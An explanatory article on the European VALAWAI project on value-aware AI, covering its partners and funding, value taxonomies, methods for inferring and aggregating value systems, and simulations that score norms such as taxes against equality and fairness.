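# The VALAWAI project on value-aware artificial intelligence

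## What VALAWAI is and what it promised

VALAWAI, short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence, is a European research project on AI systems that can work out what a person or group values, act in line with those values and explain behaviour in terms of them. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA), part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), leads the project. The researchers set out to deliver a toolbox of programs that other developers could build into their own applications, and to try the approach in hospitals, on social media and in robots for the home.

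### Values, norms and agents

A road junction with traffic lights can illustrate most of the project's vocabulary. Each driver is an agent, meaning a person or program that acts on its own decisions. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians form a multiagent system, in which what one agent does changes what the others can do. A value, such as road safety or punctuality, is something people consider important and use to judge outcomes and actions. A driver's value system is the set of values she holds and how much each one matters to her. The rule that traffic stops at a red light is a norm that governs everyone's behaviour and exists for the sake of safety.

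In *Values, Norms and AI* (2024), Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher at VALAWAI partner Studio Stelluti, calls a norm value-aligned when it properly reflects a value, and an outcome norm-aligned when it follows the norm. An outcome can follow a norm without serving the value behind it, as when a driver waits five minutes at a red light at an empty junction at night and nobody is safer for it.

Steels distinguishes awareness from alignment. He considers a system norm-aware or value-aware when it has a formal representation of the norms or values that determine its behaviour, or that it expects its users to follow. In his example, a person is aware of a norm but not aligned with it when they know the rule about red lights but go through one anyway because they are in a hurry and see no cars coming.

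The project pays much attention to norms because they are the traditional means of steering a group. Nardine Osman (2025) explains in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that researchers who want to align a single agent tend to study how it makes decisions, whereas those who want to align a multiagent system study its norms. At the junction, the first approach would change how one self-driving car weighs speed against caution, and the second would change how long the light stays red. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Steels and VALAWAI's coordinator Carles Sierra, gives other examples of norms: the protocols that physicians follow in end-of-life decisions, the community rules of social media, and the limits that designers build into a robot to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

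### Funding, dates and partners

The European Innovation Council, the EU body that backs early-stage technology, granted the project €3,926,432 through its Pathfinder programme (grant agreement 101070930), under a 2021 call named "Awareness Inside". The Hospital del Mar Research Institute (2022) announced the award on 19 April 2022 in *European Support for Validating Artificial Intelligence Tools Sensitive to Human Values*. It said that the project was planned to last four years and that the institute and its hospital would receive nearly €950,000, about a quarter of the total.

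Work probably began in about October 2022, so the project's four years would end in about September 2026. Both dates are inferences from the consortium's periodic report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The report, *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, covers a second reporting period from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2025 and refers to work from the first year. The dates also fit an undated European Innovation Council profile that describes the project as nearing its final phase.

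VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements* lists six partners:

- CSIC, through the IIIA, coordinates the project, works on the medical use case and develops the toolbox.
- The Hospital del Mar research institute in Barcelona (IMIM) also works on the medical use case, contributes to the project's model of moral cognition and helps to develop behavioural and neuroscience studies.
- The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) develops experiments on how people behave with social robots.
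- Ghent University is the other main partner on social robots.
- Sony Europe leads the social media use case. Its researchers look for signs of moral values in posts, build a plug-in for monitoring social media and define quantitative measures of value awareness.
- Studio Stelluti, in Brussels, publicises the findings and explores ways to exploit them.

Steels did more than the last entry suggests. According to DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, a promotional profile of him, he wrote the proposal and brought the consortium together.

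### The five objectives

CORDIS gives the consortium's objectives as follows:

1. Construct and implement a computational model of value awareness, the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW), which adds a layer for reflecting on values to a design taken from a theory of consciousness.
2. Develop a framework with which an AI system can analyse a situation and reach a decision in the light of values.
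3. Demonstrate that the model works adequately in three domains: social media, social robots and medical decision-making.
4. Show that value-aware AI can reduce the harmful side effects of existing AI.
5. Prototype, engineer and release a toolbox for value-aware AI.

The applicants chose two of the domains, social media and social robots, because of the harm that technology can do there. The grant text, CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, lists disinformation, polarisation and the encouragement of antisocial behaviour on social media, and manipulation and deceit by social robots. In medicine, the aim is to keep doctors' decisions in line with values, and the grant text mentions no damage from AI there. The applicants planned to develop techniques for building ethics into applications, and not to propose new guidelines or regulations, since many others were already doing so.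 Steels also separates regulation from technical work in his 2024 paper, where he argues that regulation alone cannot produce trustworthy AI and that Europe will lack influence over the technology unless it invests much more in building it.

None of the five objectives, as publicly worded, has a numerical target. Anyone can check whether a toolbox exists, but the consortium would have to devise its own test of whether the model is "adequate" in a hospital.

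### Two definitions of value-aware AI

The consortium has defined its central term at least twice, and the differences affect what would count as success.

In the grant text, value-aware AI is AI with a component "performing the same function as human moral consciousness". The applicants describe a component that acquires and maintains a value system, uses it to decide whether actions are morally acceptable, and is aware of its users' value systems, so that it understands why they act as they do and engages with them properly.

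In the toolbox documentation, VALAWAI's *Value Awareness* defines value-aware AI more plainly, as a system that can capture the relevant human value system, understand it, abide by it, and explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of those values. Osman uses nearly identical wording as a roadmap for a whole research field.

The documentation's definition no longer includes the comparison with human consciousness or the idea of an AI that maintains a value system and rules on what is morally acceptable. Instead, people supply the values, and the test is whether behaviour agrees with them, whether they are good or bad. Steels mentions that a video platform's owners might rank profit above the protection of children. A system that captured that ranking, followed it and explained itself accordingly would seem to meet the definition. The word "relevant" might exclude it, but the documentation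 ties relevance to what the stakeholders prefer.

The documentation still covers understanding users' intentions, but only in part, listing inferring the values behind a person's observed behaviour as one possible use. Explanation, which the grant text mentioned only as a general aim for European AI, is now part of the definition.

The newer definition is much easier to test, because an examiner can compare a system's stated reasons with the values its users gave it, while there is no agreed procedure for detecting moral consciousness. But in the periodic report that runs to March 2025, the consortium still argues that AI systems should be morally capable and self-aware.

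The researchers also disagree somewhat about how awareness relates to alignment. In *VALAWAI*, a talk by the Sony team, Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025) rank alignment below awareness and awareness below consciousness. Della Santina and colleagues write that value awareness "goes beyond" alignment, and compare it to the awareness of firefighters who have a clear picture of the building, the people inside and the burning materials, and so can choose a course of action and explain their choice afterwards. Ranking alignment below awareness is hard to reconcile with Steels's red light example, in which somebody is aware of a norm and breaks it. The documentation's definition avoids the conflict by making abiding by values part of being aware of them.

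### Four capabilities and one rule

According to the documentation, a system needs four technical capabilities to meet the definition. Suppose a city wanted a value-aware program to run the traffic lights at a junction.

- Value acquisition means finding out what the residents care about and how much, by asking them, by learning from data or by both. The answers depend on context, since fairness between drivers and pedestrians need not mean what fairness means in a tax office.
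- Value representation and reasoning means putting those values into a form that a program can calculate with, such as injuries per year for safety, and noticing conflicts. A longer red phase may protect pedestrians and make everyone's journey slower.
- Value alignment means assessing how far a given behaviour, here a proposed timing of the lights, promotes each value. The assessment may be a number or a judgement in words.
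- Value-based explainability means relating what the program does to the values behind it, for instance when it tells an impatient driver that the light is slow because there is a school next door.

Osman counts three pillars because she merges acquisition and representation. She acknowledges that research on the explanation pillar remains underdeveloped, which is awkward for a project that had by then included explanation in its definition.

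The documentation applies the same capabilities to norms. A system could check whether a rule serves a value, infer which values a rule implies, recommend a rule, or select one on its own. It could also help a person think about how their values should develop, or help a group agree on shared ones. But the project holds that deciding on value systems remains "a strictly human prerogative", and that an AI may only adopt those its stakeholders provide.

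The rule is hard to keep. Osman wants AI to be able either to aggregate individual value systems into one that represents the collective or to help the collective agree through argumentation and negotiation. With aggregation, the result depends on the method. If a few residents care intensely about safety and most care mildly about speed, averaging the strength of their preferences may put safety first, while counting how many people prefer each will put speed first. Whoever picks the method settles part of the question, so a human still decides, but that person may be a programmer rather than a resident.

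### The case against alignment by curated data

In its periodic report, the VALAWAI consortium argues that the current practice of aligning AI systems simply with curated data is insufficient. It also observes that users credit AI systems with intentions and value awareness that the systems lack, which it calls confusing and in some cases dangerous. The *Introduction* to VALAWAI's toolbox states that developers must therefore explicitly program into AI what people find self-evident among themselves.

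Steels argues in his 2024 paper that a text generator such as ChatGPT picks up the norms and values of the people whose writing it learns from, which may not be the ones its users expect. He writes that "a developer can only influence the system by the selection of the data", and because the system needs so much data, its values may end up strongly biased or in conflict with society's by accident. It is also hard to hold anyone to these values, because they can change at the owner's whim, or imperceptibly as the system trains on more data, whereas legal norms are vetted and publicly approved. If the norms and values were represented explicitly, a user blocked by a platform could ask why and learn which rule she broke and what value it reflects. In the DeepSync profile, Steels calls generative AI "a prediction machine" that does not grasp meaning.

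People who align models by training can object that the claim about data selection is wrong. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind such text generators, do more than choose the training text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. CNRS News' *AI needs to align with human values*, a critical account from the French national research centre, accepts that this produces more appropriate answers, but calls the resulting alignment "weak" because the AI does not understand what human values mean.

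The reply is stronger against VALAWAI's alternative of expressing values as formulas. A formula for fairness contains only what its author thought of, while judgements on thousands of cases also contain what the judges could never have written down. According to CNRS News, nobody can express mathematically all the restrictions in a complex environment. That remark concerns numerical rewards and punishments, but it applies equally to formulas for values. Osman grants that the meaning of a value can shift with time, context and person, and Steels points out that parliaments deliberately leave laws partly vague so that courts can adapt them. VALAWAI's own researchers also use large language models to assess values in their work on social robots.

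Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), who are outside the project, share its diagnosis. They argue that most work on alignment, including work on improving human feedback, neglects what alignment requires. They reserve "strong" alignment for systems with cognitive abilities such as understanding and reasoning about agents' intentions. Their argument gives VALAWAI only limited support, because a program that computes a score from a stored formula does not understand anyone's intentions either.

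The project's strongest argument is that an explicit formula for a value can be inspected. Feedback training spreads people's preferences over a model's numerical parameters, where no outsider can read them, and when the model gives a moral reason for an answer, it is hard to tell whether that reason produced the answer. With an explicit formula, anyone can trace a score back to the definition of the value and dispute it. This argument is about accountability and leaves open which kind of system behaves better. It holds only if the formula governs what the system does. If a language model chooses the action and the formula is only used to comment on it afterwards, most of the advantage is lost.

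Steels favors giving AI explicit values, but he sees an increase in technocratic control as the biggest danger, because values can remain in a system after the conditions that justified them have changed. He writes that researchers should not rush value-aware AI into real-world settings until they know how to keep such systems adaptable and how to respect people's privacy and self-determination.

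## Writing down values so that a program can use them

AI researchers have mostly not written values as formulas that outsiders could read and dispute. As Osman observes, they usually specify values through labels such as "fairness", without formally defining them. People can interpret these labels from experience, but a conventional program cannot, because a label doesn't specify a quantity to measure or a condition to check. A language model can respond to the label alone, and VALAWAI's robotics researchers do use values written as plain text, but it is then hard to tell which meaning the model applied.

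### Three formulas for income inequality

Even a value that looks measurable can be written as several formulas. Osman gives the example of income inequality, which economists measure with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others.

The Gini index is the average gap between the incomes of two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. The Palma ratio is the total income of the richest tenth divided by that of the poorest 40%, and it leaves out everybody in between. The Theil index divides each person's income by the average, multiplies that ratio by its logarithm, and averages the results. In all three, a higher number means more inequality.

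Take two invented villages with ten residents each and a total income of 100:

| Village | Incomes | Gini | Theil | Palma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four people on 5, five on 12, one on 20 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| B | seven people on 6, two on 19, one on 20 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Village B is more unequal by the Gini and Theil indices, but village A is more unequal by the Palma ratio. The poorest four people in B earn slightly more than the poorest four in A, which lowers B's Palma ratio, and the ratio leaves out the three other residents of B who are just as poor. A program instructed to prefer the more equal village would choose A or B depending on which formula its programmer had picked.

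### A tree that ends in checkable conditions

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a value taxonomy, a structure that holds an abstract value and its competing formulas together. The taxonomy starts from the abstract value, branches into more specific interpretations of it, and ends in conditions that a program can check. VALAWAI and two Spanish projects helped to fund the work.

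Their example comes from uHelp, an app developed at the IIIA that people use to find help among their acquaintances, such as a substitute at work or some chairs for a party. In design meetings, potential users raised fairness as an important value. The first community to adopt the app was a group of single mothers, who wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer it.

Formally, a value taxonomy is a triple *V* = (*N*, *E*, *I*):

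- *N* is the set of nodes. A label node holds only a name, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node holds a condition that a program can verify in a given state of the world.
- *E* is the set of arrows, each running from a more general concept to a more specific one. A concept may have several parents, as "equal treatment" does under both "social justice" and "equality", but the arrows never form a loop. Property nodes have no children.
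- *I* assigns each node an importance, or leaves it undefined.

The builder chooses the importance scale. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values underlies much of this work, had people rate values from −1 (opposed to the value) to 7 (of supreme importance). Osman and d'Inverno use a range from −1 to 1 in their example, so that people can also oppose a value to different degrees.

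The numbers have to be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno want the aggregate to meet three conditions: the order of the children doesn't matter (symmetry), children of equal importance give the parent that same importance (idempotence), and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's (monotonicity). A parent's importance therefore always lies between those of its least and most important children, so the aggregate must be a kind of average. They choose the simple average. People then need to supply only some of the numbers, and an algorithm calculates the rest.

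With the importance that Osman and d'Inverno give to the single mothers' conditions, a simplified tree looks like this:

- Fairness: 0.75
  - Balanced give and take: 0.8
    - *Condition:* a member asks for help no more often than she offers it: 0.8
  - Balanced division of labour: 0.7
    - *Condition:* the app spreads tasks evenly over the volunteers: 0.7

People could dispute the conditions as much as the labels. To check that tasks are evenly spread, for example, the program tests whether the difference between the actual distribution and a perfectly even one stays below a threshold. Somebody has to choose the threshold and how to measure the difference. Conditions can also apply to actions themselves, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable, so the taxonomy covers more than outcomes.

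The tree leaves out one condition, which the mothers give an importance of 0. It compares a member's requests with the number of times others chose her to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the community started with this condition, then found that some volunteers never got picked, so the app barred them from asking for help. Counting her offers to help instead fixes the problem. The old condition must be removed before the averaging, because keeping it with its 0 would lower balanced give and take to 0.4 and fairness to 0.55, although nobody had come to care less about either.

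The paper's published formula for give and take appears to contain a mistake. In words, fairness here means that members do not ask for more help than they volunteer. But the printed condition requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, which only members who ask for more than they offer can meet. The scoring rule has the same problem, so a member who asked for help ten times and offered it once would score better than one who did the reverse. The tree above follows the definition in words, which is evidently what was meant.

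### Groups, contexts and change

Another community, volunteers who support older people, later discussed using uHelp. Older people usually ask for help without offering any, so judging fairness by balanced give and take would have marked them as greedy. For these volunteers, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among themselves.

Osman and d'Inverno handle the difference by adding the new interpretation to a general taxonomy for the whole app. Each community then gets its own version, with the same nodes and arrows but its own numbers for importance. The volunteers set both give-and-take conditions to 0 and the even division of labour to 0.9. The single mothers then saw the new condition, liked it and gave it 0.7, so it entered their tree. A value changes over time in the same way, as people add nodes or revise the numbers. An interpretation that a community abandons remains in the general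 taxonomy, where others can still find it.

Each taxonomy belongs to a person, a community, an organisation or a whole culture. A group's taxonomy describes the group as a whole, and individual members may hold different ones. The notation can also represent what one party believes another values, which a program needs to reason about its users. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should choose its taxonomy. A company might decide alone for the robot it builds, a hospital might elect a board of doctors to decide, and the users of an app might vote.

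The paper contains a worked example but no experiment, and its importance numbers are illustrative. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that existing methods for learning and combining values cannot yet handle anything as complex as a taxonomy.

### Inferring values from what people say and choose

People can state their values explicitly for a program, which takes a lot of effort, or the program can infer them, which can lead to errors. Enrico Liscio and colleagues split inference into three steps in 2023, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). Value identification finds the values that matter in a given setting. Value system estimation works out how much each person cares about each value. Value aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group.

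At the road junction, the city could read residents' comments from a public consultation and find that they mention safety, speed and noise. It could then estimate each resident's priorities from the light timings she votes for, and combine the priorities of the whole neighbourhood.

Votes may not be enough for the estimation step. A resident who votes for a longer red light may care about pedestrians, or she may dislike the sound of cars accelerating under her window. In the propositions accompanying his doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio claims that estimating value preferences requires people's own justifications in natural language, and that people construct these preferences when they make a decision. If the second claim is right, a program that stores last year's priorities may be storing preferences that no longer exist. Both claims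 are positions to defend, not experimental results.

### Combining many value systems into one

The best-known aggregation method comes from *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, which appeared in spring 2022, probably before VALAWAI started. Osman and d'Inverno use the method to combine the taxonomies of three uHelp members.

The method looks for the consensus that lies closest to everybody's value system, and a parameter *p* sets what "closest" means. In the simplest case, each person *i* gives a value the importance *aᵢ*, and the consensus is the number *x* that minimises

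(|*x* − *a*₁|ᵖ + |*x* − *a*₂|ᵖ + … + |*x* − *a*ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, this is the sum of everyone's distances from the consensus, so the method minimises total dissatisfaction, which is the utilitarian choice. As *p* grows, large distances count for more. At *p* = ∞ only the largest distance counts, so the method minimises the dissatisfaction of whoever is furthest from the consensus, which is the egalitarian choice.

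Suppose three residents each divide one point between safety and speed. Ana gives 0.8 to safety, Ben gives 0.7, and Carla, who drives to work through the junction, gives 0.1.

| *p* | Consensus on safety | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Carla's distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| ∞ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

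With *p* = 1, the result is the middle person's view, and safety comes first, as two of the three residents want. With *p* = ∞, the result is halfway between the two most extreme views, and speed comes first, although only Carla prefers it.

The setting also affects who gains by exaggerating. If Carla claims that safety means nothing to her, the consensus at *p* = ∞ drops from 0.45 to 0.40. At *p* = 1 it stays at 0.70, as it would for any answer of hers below 0.70. Because the egalitarian setting protects outliers, people can gain by pretending to be outliers.

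In *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support*, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to real data from the European Values Study, a large survey, and from a Participatory Value Evaluation, a form of public consultation. They found that different ethical principles produce different consensus value systems, and they offer these results as practical guidance for decision-makers. Someone still has to choose *p*, but it is a single number that residents can debate.

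In the example, *p* = 2 gives a consensus of 0.53, which nobody holds. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object to any single consensus for this reason, and because some people may refuse to accept it. In their alternative, each person states a value system and how far she is willing to move from it. The program links people with similar systems. Each person then repeatedly averages her system with those of the people she is linked to, but is pulled back towards her own starting point, more strongly on the values she cares about most. A link lasts only while the agreement stays within both people's limits, so the population splits into groups, each with its own value system. Ana and Ben would probably settle between 0.7 and 0.8, and Carla would be left on her own.

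Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on the same two kinds of data and report that individuals did substantially better than under existing methods. They measured how close the agreed system stays to a person's original one. Having more groups improves this score almost automatically, since a person in a group of one gets a perfect score. Several agreements suit an app like uHelp, where each community can follow its own rules, but are less useful at a junction, where everyone shares one set of traffic lights.

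### Learning value systems from choices

In two papers, a team at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid tries to learn from people's choices what values mean and how much people care about them. Both papers acknowledge COSASS and VAE, a Spanish project that also helped fund Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, but neither acknowledges VALAWAI. The 2025 paper also acknowledges AGROBOTS, a project of the university that the Madrid region funds, and the 2026 paper also acknowledges a Spanish grant named EVASAI. One author of the 2025 paper works at CSIC, which coordinates VALAWAI, but the work is not a VALAWAI result.

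In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues used data on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

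Their program gives every route a score for each value. To compare two routes with scores *s* and *t*, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability of preferring the first at eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A person's value system is a set of weights on the three scores. The program sorts travellers into groups and finds weights for each group, to reproduce as many of their choices as possible while keeping the groups distinct.

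The program reproduced 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average with a single value system for all travellers, and 84.5% with three groups. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared almost only about comfort, 88 in one that put time first, and 38 in one that put cost first. The program had no information about the purpose of the trips, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group, against 9% overall, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, against 8%. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. The number of groups was partly the researchers' judgement. Their quality score was highest for two groups, but they rejected that option because two groups represented the travellers hardly better than one.

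The learned meanings deserve less confidence. The travellers never said which route they found more comfortable. The researchers wrote the definitions themselves: shorter is more time-efficient, cheaper is more cost-efficient, and a route with fewer changes and more frequent trains is more comfortable. The program matched these definitions perfectly, so it recovered what the researchers had put in. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other more frequent trains, the definition did not settle which was more comfortable, and the program could score either one higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this gap explains why the single value system consisted of comfort alone. The "comfort" scores may therefore also reflect whatever else influenced the travellers.

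They also trained an ordinary preference model without values, which reproduced about 96% of the choices. The model that explained the choices through three simple values was some 12 percentage points less accurate.

The 2026 paper covers sequences of decisions, such as the turns in a drive, and uses only simulated agents. Its method first learns what the values mean from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves a value than the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, to find the weight an agent puts on each value.

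In a simulated high-rise fire, agents weighed professionalism (sound and careful practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible whatever the risk). Using the meanings it had learned for these values, the program ranked over 98% of random pairs of sequences correctly. It estimated the weights as 0.401 and 0.601, close to the true values of 0.4 and 0.6.

In a simulation of Shanghai's roads, drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes inferred the wrong weights. One type of driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. This happened because faster roads also tend to save fuel, so different weights can explain the same trips. This is a serious weakness for a project that counts explanation as part of value awareness. A navigation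 program built this way could pick the right route for such a driver but wrongly explain that she chose it partly for the environment.

The test conditions also favoured the method. The simulated agents made decisions the way the method assumes, by adding up weighted values. In the second step the program used the agents' full decision rules, whereas a real application would have only a sample of trips. The first step needed 10,000 comparisons in the fire scenario and 7,000 in the road scenario, far more than a panel of doctors or firefighters is likely to provide. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real data.

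### Contested meanings

People disagree about both what values mean and how much they matter. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of friends deciding how to travel. One of them rates a private car 7 out of 7 for safety and car sharing 1. Another rates the car 3 and sharing 5, because he thinks he drives badly. Any single formula for "safe" would misrepresent at least one friend's view.

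Osman replies that a program should learn the meanings for each context from the people concerned, through their feedback or their behaviour. For instance, the plan at the Hospital del Mar is for doctors to mark which ethical principles a treatment promotes, so that an algorithm can search for formulas that fit their judgements.

The reply helps when people in one setting broadly agree, as doctors may about patient autonomy, but it helps less when they disagree. Both Madrid papers assume that everyone in a population shares one meaning for each value, and both say that this may not hold in multicultural societies. Neither tests the assumption, because the meanings came from the researchers in the train study and from the simulation in the other.

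Another problem with learning from behaviour is that choices reflect people's circumstances as well as their values. The travellers in the cost group had incomes about 9% below average and less access to a car. They may value thrift, or they may just have less money. A program that recorded thrift as their value would keep offering them the cheapest option after their finances improved. Asking people for their reasons, as Liscio recommends, would help to distinguish their values from their circumstances.

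Learned meanings can also be as hard to read as the models that VALAWAI criticises. The train study stores each meaning in a small neural network and lists the difficulty of interpreting these networks among its limitations. Osman's plan for the hospital avoids this problem because the algorithm searches for formulas, which a doctor could read and reject.

The taxonomy offers a more modest answer to the objection. It fixes a meaning while the program runs, but it keeps rival meanings side by side and lets a community change its mind, as the single mothers did in the uHelp example. This works only if the people whose values are at stake can see the conditions as well as the labels. But Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the labels and engineers to write the conditions. If the work had been divided that way, the single mothers would have approved "balanced give and take" without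 seeing that its formula rewarded the members who took the most.

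## Scoring rules and decisions against a value

A formula for a value, such as the uHelp condition that nobody asks for more help than she offers, scores one state of the world at a time. To score a rule, a program also has to work out which states the rule leads to. VALAWAI's central calculation simulates a model of the group under a set of norms and applies the formula to the group's final state.

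### The alignment formula

VALAWAI's *Alignment calculator*, a page of the toolbox documentation, sets out the method. The user supplies a model of the system that the norms govern and a value semantics function *fᵥ*, which takes a state of the world and returns a number for how well that state serves the value *v*. The program simulates the system many times under the set of norms *N*, scores the final state of each run with *fᵥ*, and averages the scores:

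Algn(*N*, *v*) = Σ *fᵥ*(*s*) / |*S*|

Here *S* is the collection of final states, |*S*| is the number of states in it, and the sum runs over every state *s* in *S*. The runs differ because they involve chance, and taking a random sample of them instead of working through every possible run is called Monte Carlo sampling. In Montes and Sierra (2022), *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, the paper behind the calculator, scores range from −1 for a state that strongly opposes the value to 1 for a state that strongly promotes it.

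For example, four people in an invented village hold 2, 4, 6 and 8 coins. The value is equality, scored as 1 − 2 × the Gini index. The village's Gini index is 0.25, so it scores 0.5 without any norm.

The village then introduces a 25% tax and shares the proceeds equally. If everybody pays, the fund collects 5 coins and each villager gets 1.25 back. If the richest villager evades the tax, the fund collects only 3 coins and everyone, including him, gets 0.75 back. If inspectors make him pay half the time, each outcome occurs half the time.

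| Norms | Final holdings | Alignment with equality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.5 |
| Tax, everybody pays | 2.75, 4.25, 5.75, 7.25 | 0.625 |
| Tax, the richest evades | 2.25, 3.75, 5.25, 8.75 | 0.475 |
| Tax, the evader pays half the time | one or the other of the two above | 0.55 |

A tax meant to promote equality can therefore leave the village less equal than no tax, and nobody could tell this from the text of the norm. The 0.55 in the last row is the average of two outcomes, neither of which is 0.55. A cautious village might prefer a norm that always led to 0.55, but that norm would get the same alignment.

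### Where the formula came from

The formula is older than VALAWAI. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defined a value through preferences between states. For a given agent and value, Prf(*s*, *s′*) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the agent prefers *s′* to *s*. A norm changes the results of actions, as a 20% income tax changes what happens when an agent receives her salary. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference over every step of every path that the world can take under the norm. The approach is consequentialist, meaning that a norm's alignment depends only on outcomes.

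The calculator scores only final states, while the program adds up the preferences along each path. If the preference between two states is the difference between their scores, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving only the final score minus the starting score. Both methods then rank norms in the same order, provided that all paths start from the same state and have the same length. For other formulas, the intermediate states also matter.

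Sierra and colleagues also note that a group's view of several values can depend on the order in which the scores are combined. Suppose that one resident near a junction gives a longer red light 0.8 for safety and −0.2 for speed, and another gives it −0.2 for safety and 0.8 for speed. If each resident first takes the lower of her two scores, both get −0.2, and the group's average is −0.2. If the group first averages the scores for each value, both values get 0.3, and the lower score is 0.3. The group therefore opposes the longer light in the first case and supports it in the second. Using plain averages at both stages gives the same result in either order.

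Their test case was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player nothing. The researchers compared three norms:

- no tax;
- an incremental tax, which takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from a gain of 3;
- a flat tax of one third.

They scored each norm with four formulas for "equality", from one that depends only on the relative gap between the players to one that depends only on the judging player's own gain. For each case they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, in which players chose at random among the moves allowed to them.

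The choice of formula could reverse the ranking of the norms. When the judging player always cooperated and the other moved freely, the incremental tax ranked first under the strict formula but last under the formula for own gain, behind no tax and the flat tax. The flat tax and no tax always tied under the strict formula, because taking a third from both players doesn't change the relative gap between them. When both players moved freely, all three norms tied under every formula.

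One of the four formulas does not match its description. As described, it makes the player prefer a higher personal gain only if equality does not fall. The printed version instead subtracts half the other player's proportional gain from half of one's own. If both players hold 10 and the judging player wins 9 while the other wins nothing, the score is about +0.24, although equality has fallen. Readers can find this mistake, like the one in the uHelp formula, because the formulas are published, but two slips in the group's examples also show how easily such mistakes happen.

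Montes and Sierra published the final-state version in July 2022, probably a few months before VALAWAI started, and acknowledged four other grants. Their earlier conference paper, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), had introduced the ideas behind the toolbox's other two calculators. VALAWAI's contribution was to turn this work into toolbox components. CORDIS also lists a software library for calculating value alignment, with a CSIC registration dated 12 December 2024.

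### The tax game

Once a program can score any set of norms, it can search for the set with the highest score. Montes and Sierra demonstrate this on a simulated society of 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax and the other 190 always pay. In every round the program sorts the agents by wealth into five equal groups and applies four norms:

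- Collection sets a tax rate on wealth for each fifth.
- Redistribution sets the share of the common fund that each fifth gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%.
- Detection sets the chance of catching an evader, which the researchers capped at one half to mimic the struggles of real tax authorities.
- Punishment sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The norms have twelve adjustable numbers in total. The researchers scored equality as in the village above. They took fairness to mean that evaders should suffer for evading, and scored it by doubling the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth and subtracting 1. To promote both values at once, they multiplied the two scores and made the result negative if both scores were negative.

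Montes and Sierra searched with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding. The program starts with 100 random sets of norms and scores each on 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. It picks two sets at random and keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent the same way, and blends their numbers into new sets. The best five sets pass unchanged into the next generation. The program stops when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without progress, or after 500 generations in total. Montes and Sierra call the results optimal, but the searches for equality and fairness stopped because a set had scored above 0.9.

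They also ran a search for the norms whose lower score, of the two values, is as high as possible. The table gives the alignment of each resulting set of norms:

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product of both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
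| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms for equality lowered the Gini index from about 0.33 to about 0.03. They also let most of the evaders become the richest agents in the society.

The norms for fairness put more than 96% of the evaders in the poorest fifth, mostly through taxes and redistribution, since detection and fines were about as strict as under the equality norms. They taxed the top two fifths, where undetected evaders collect, at 72% and 66%, and gave the largest share of the fund, 42%, to the middle fifth. The poorest fifth was taxed at 1% and received 2% of the fund, so neither the evaders nor the honest agents in it could climb out. Montes and Sierra report that these norms impoverished many law-abiding agents. The fairness formula counts only where the evaders end up, so this harm did not lower the score, which was 0.93.

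### Measuring whether values are compatible

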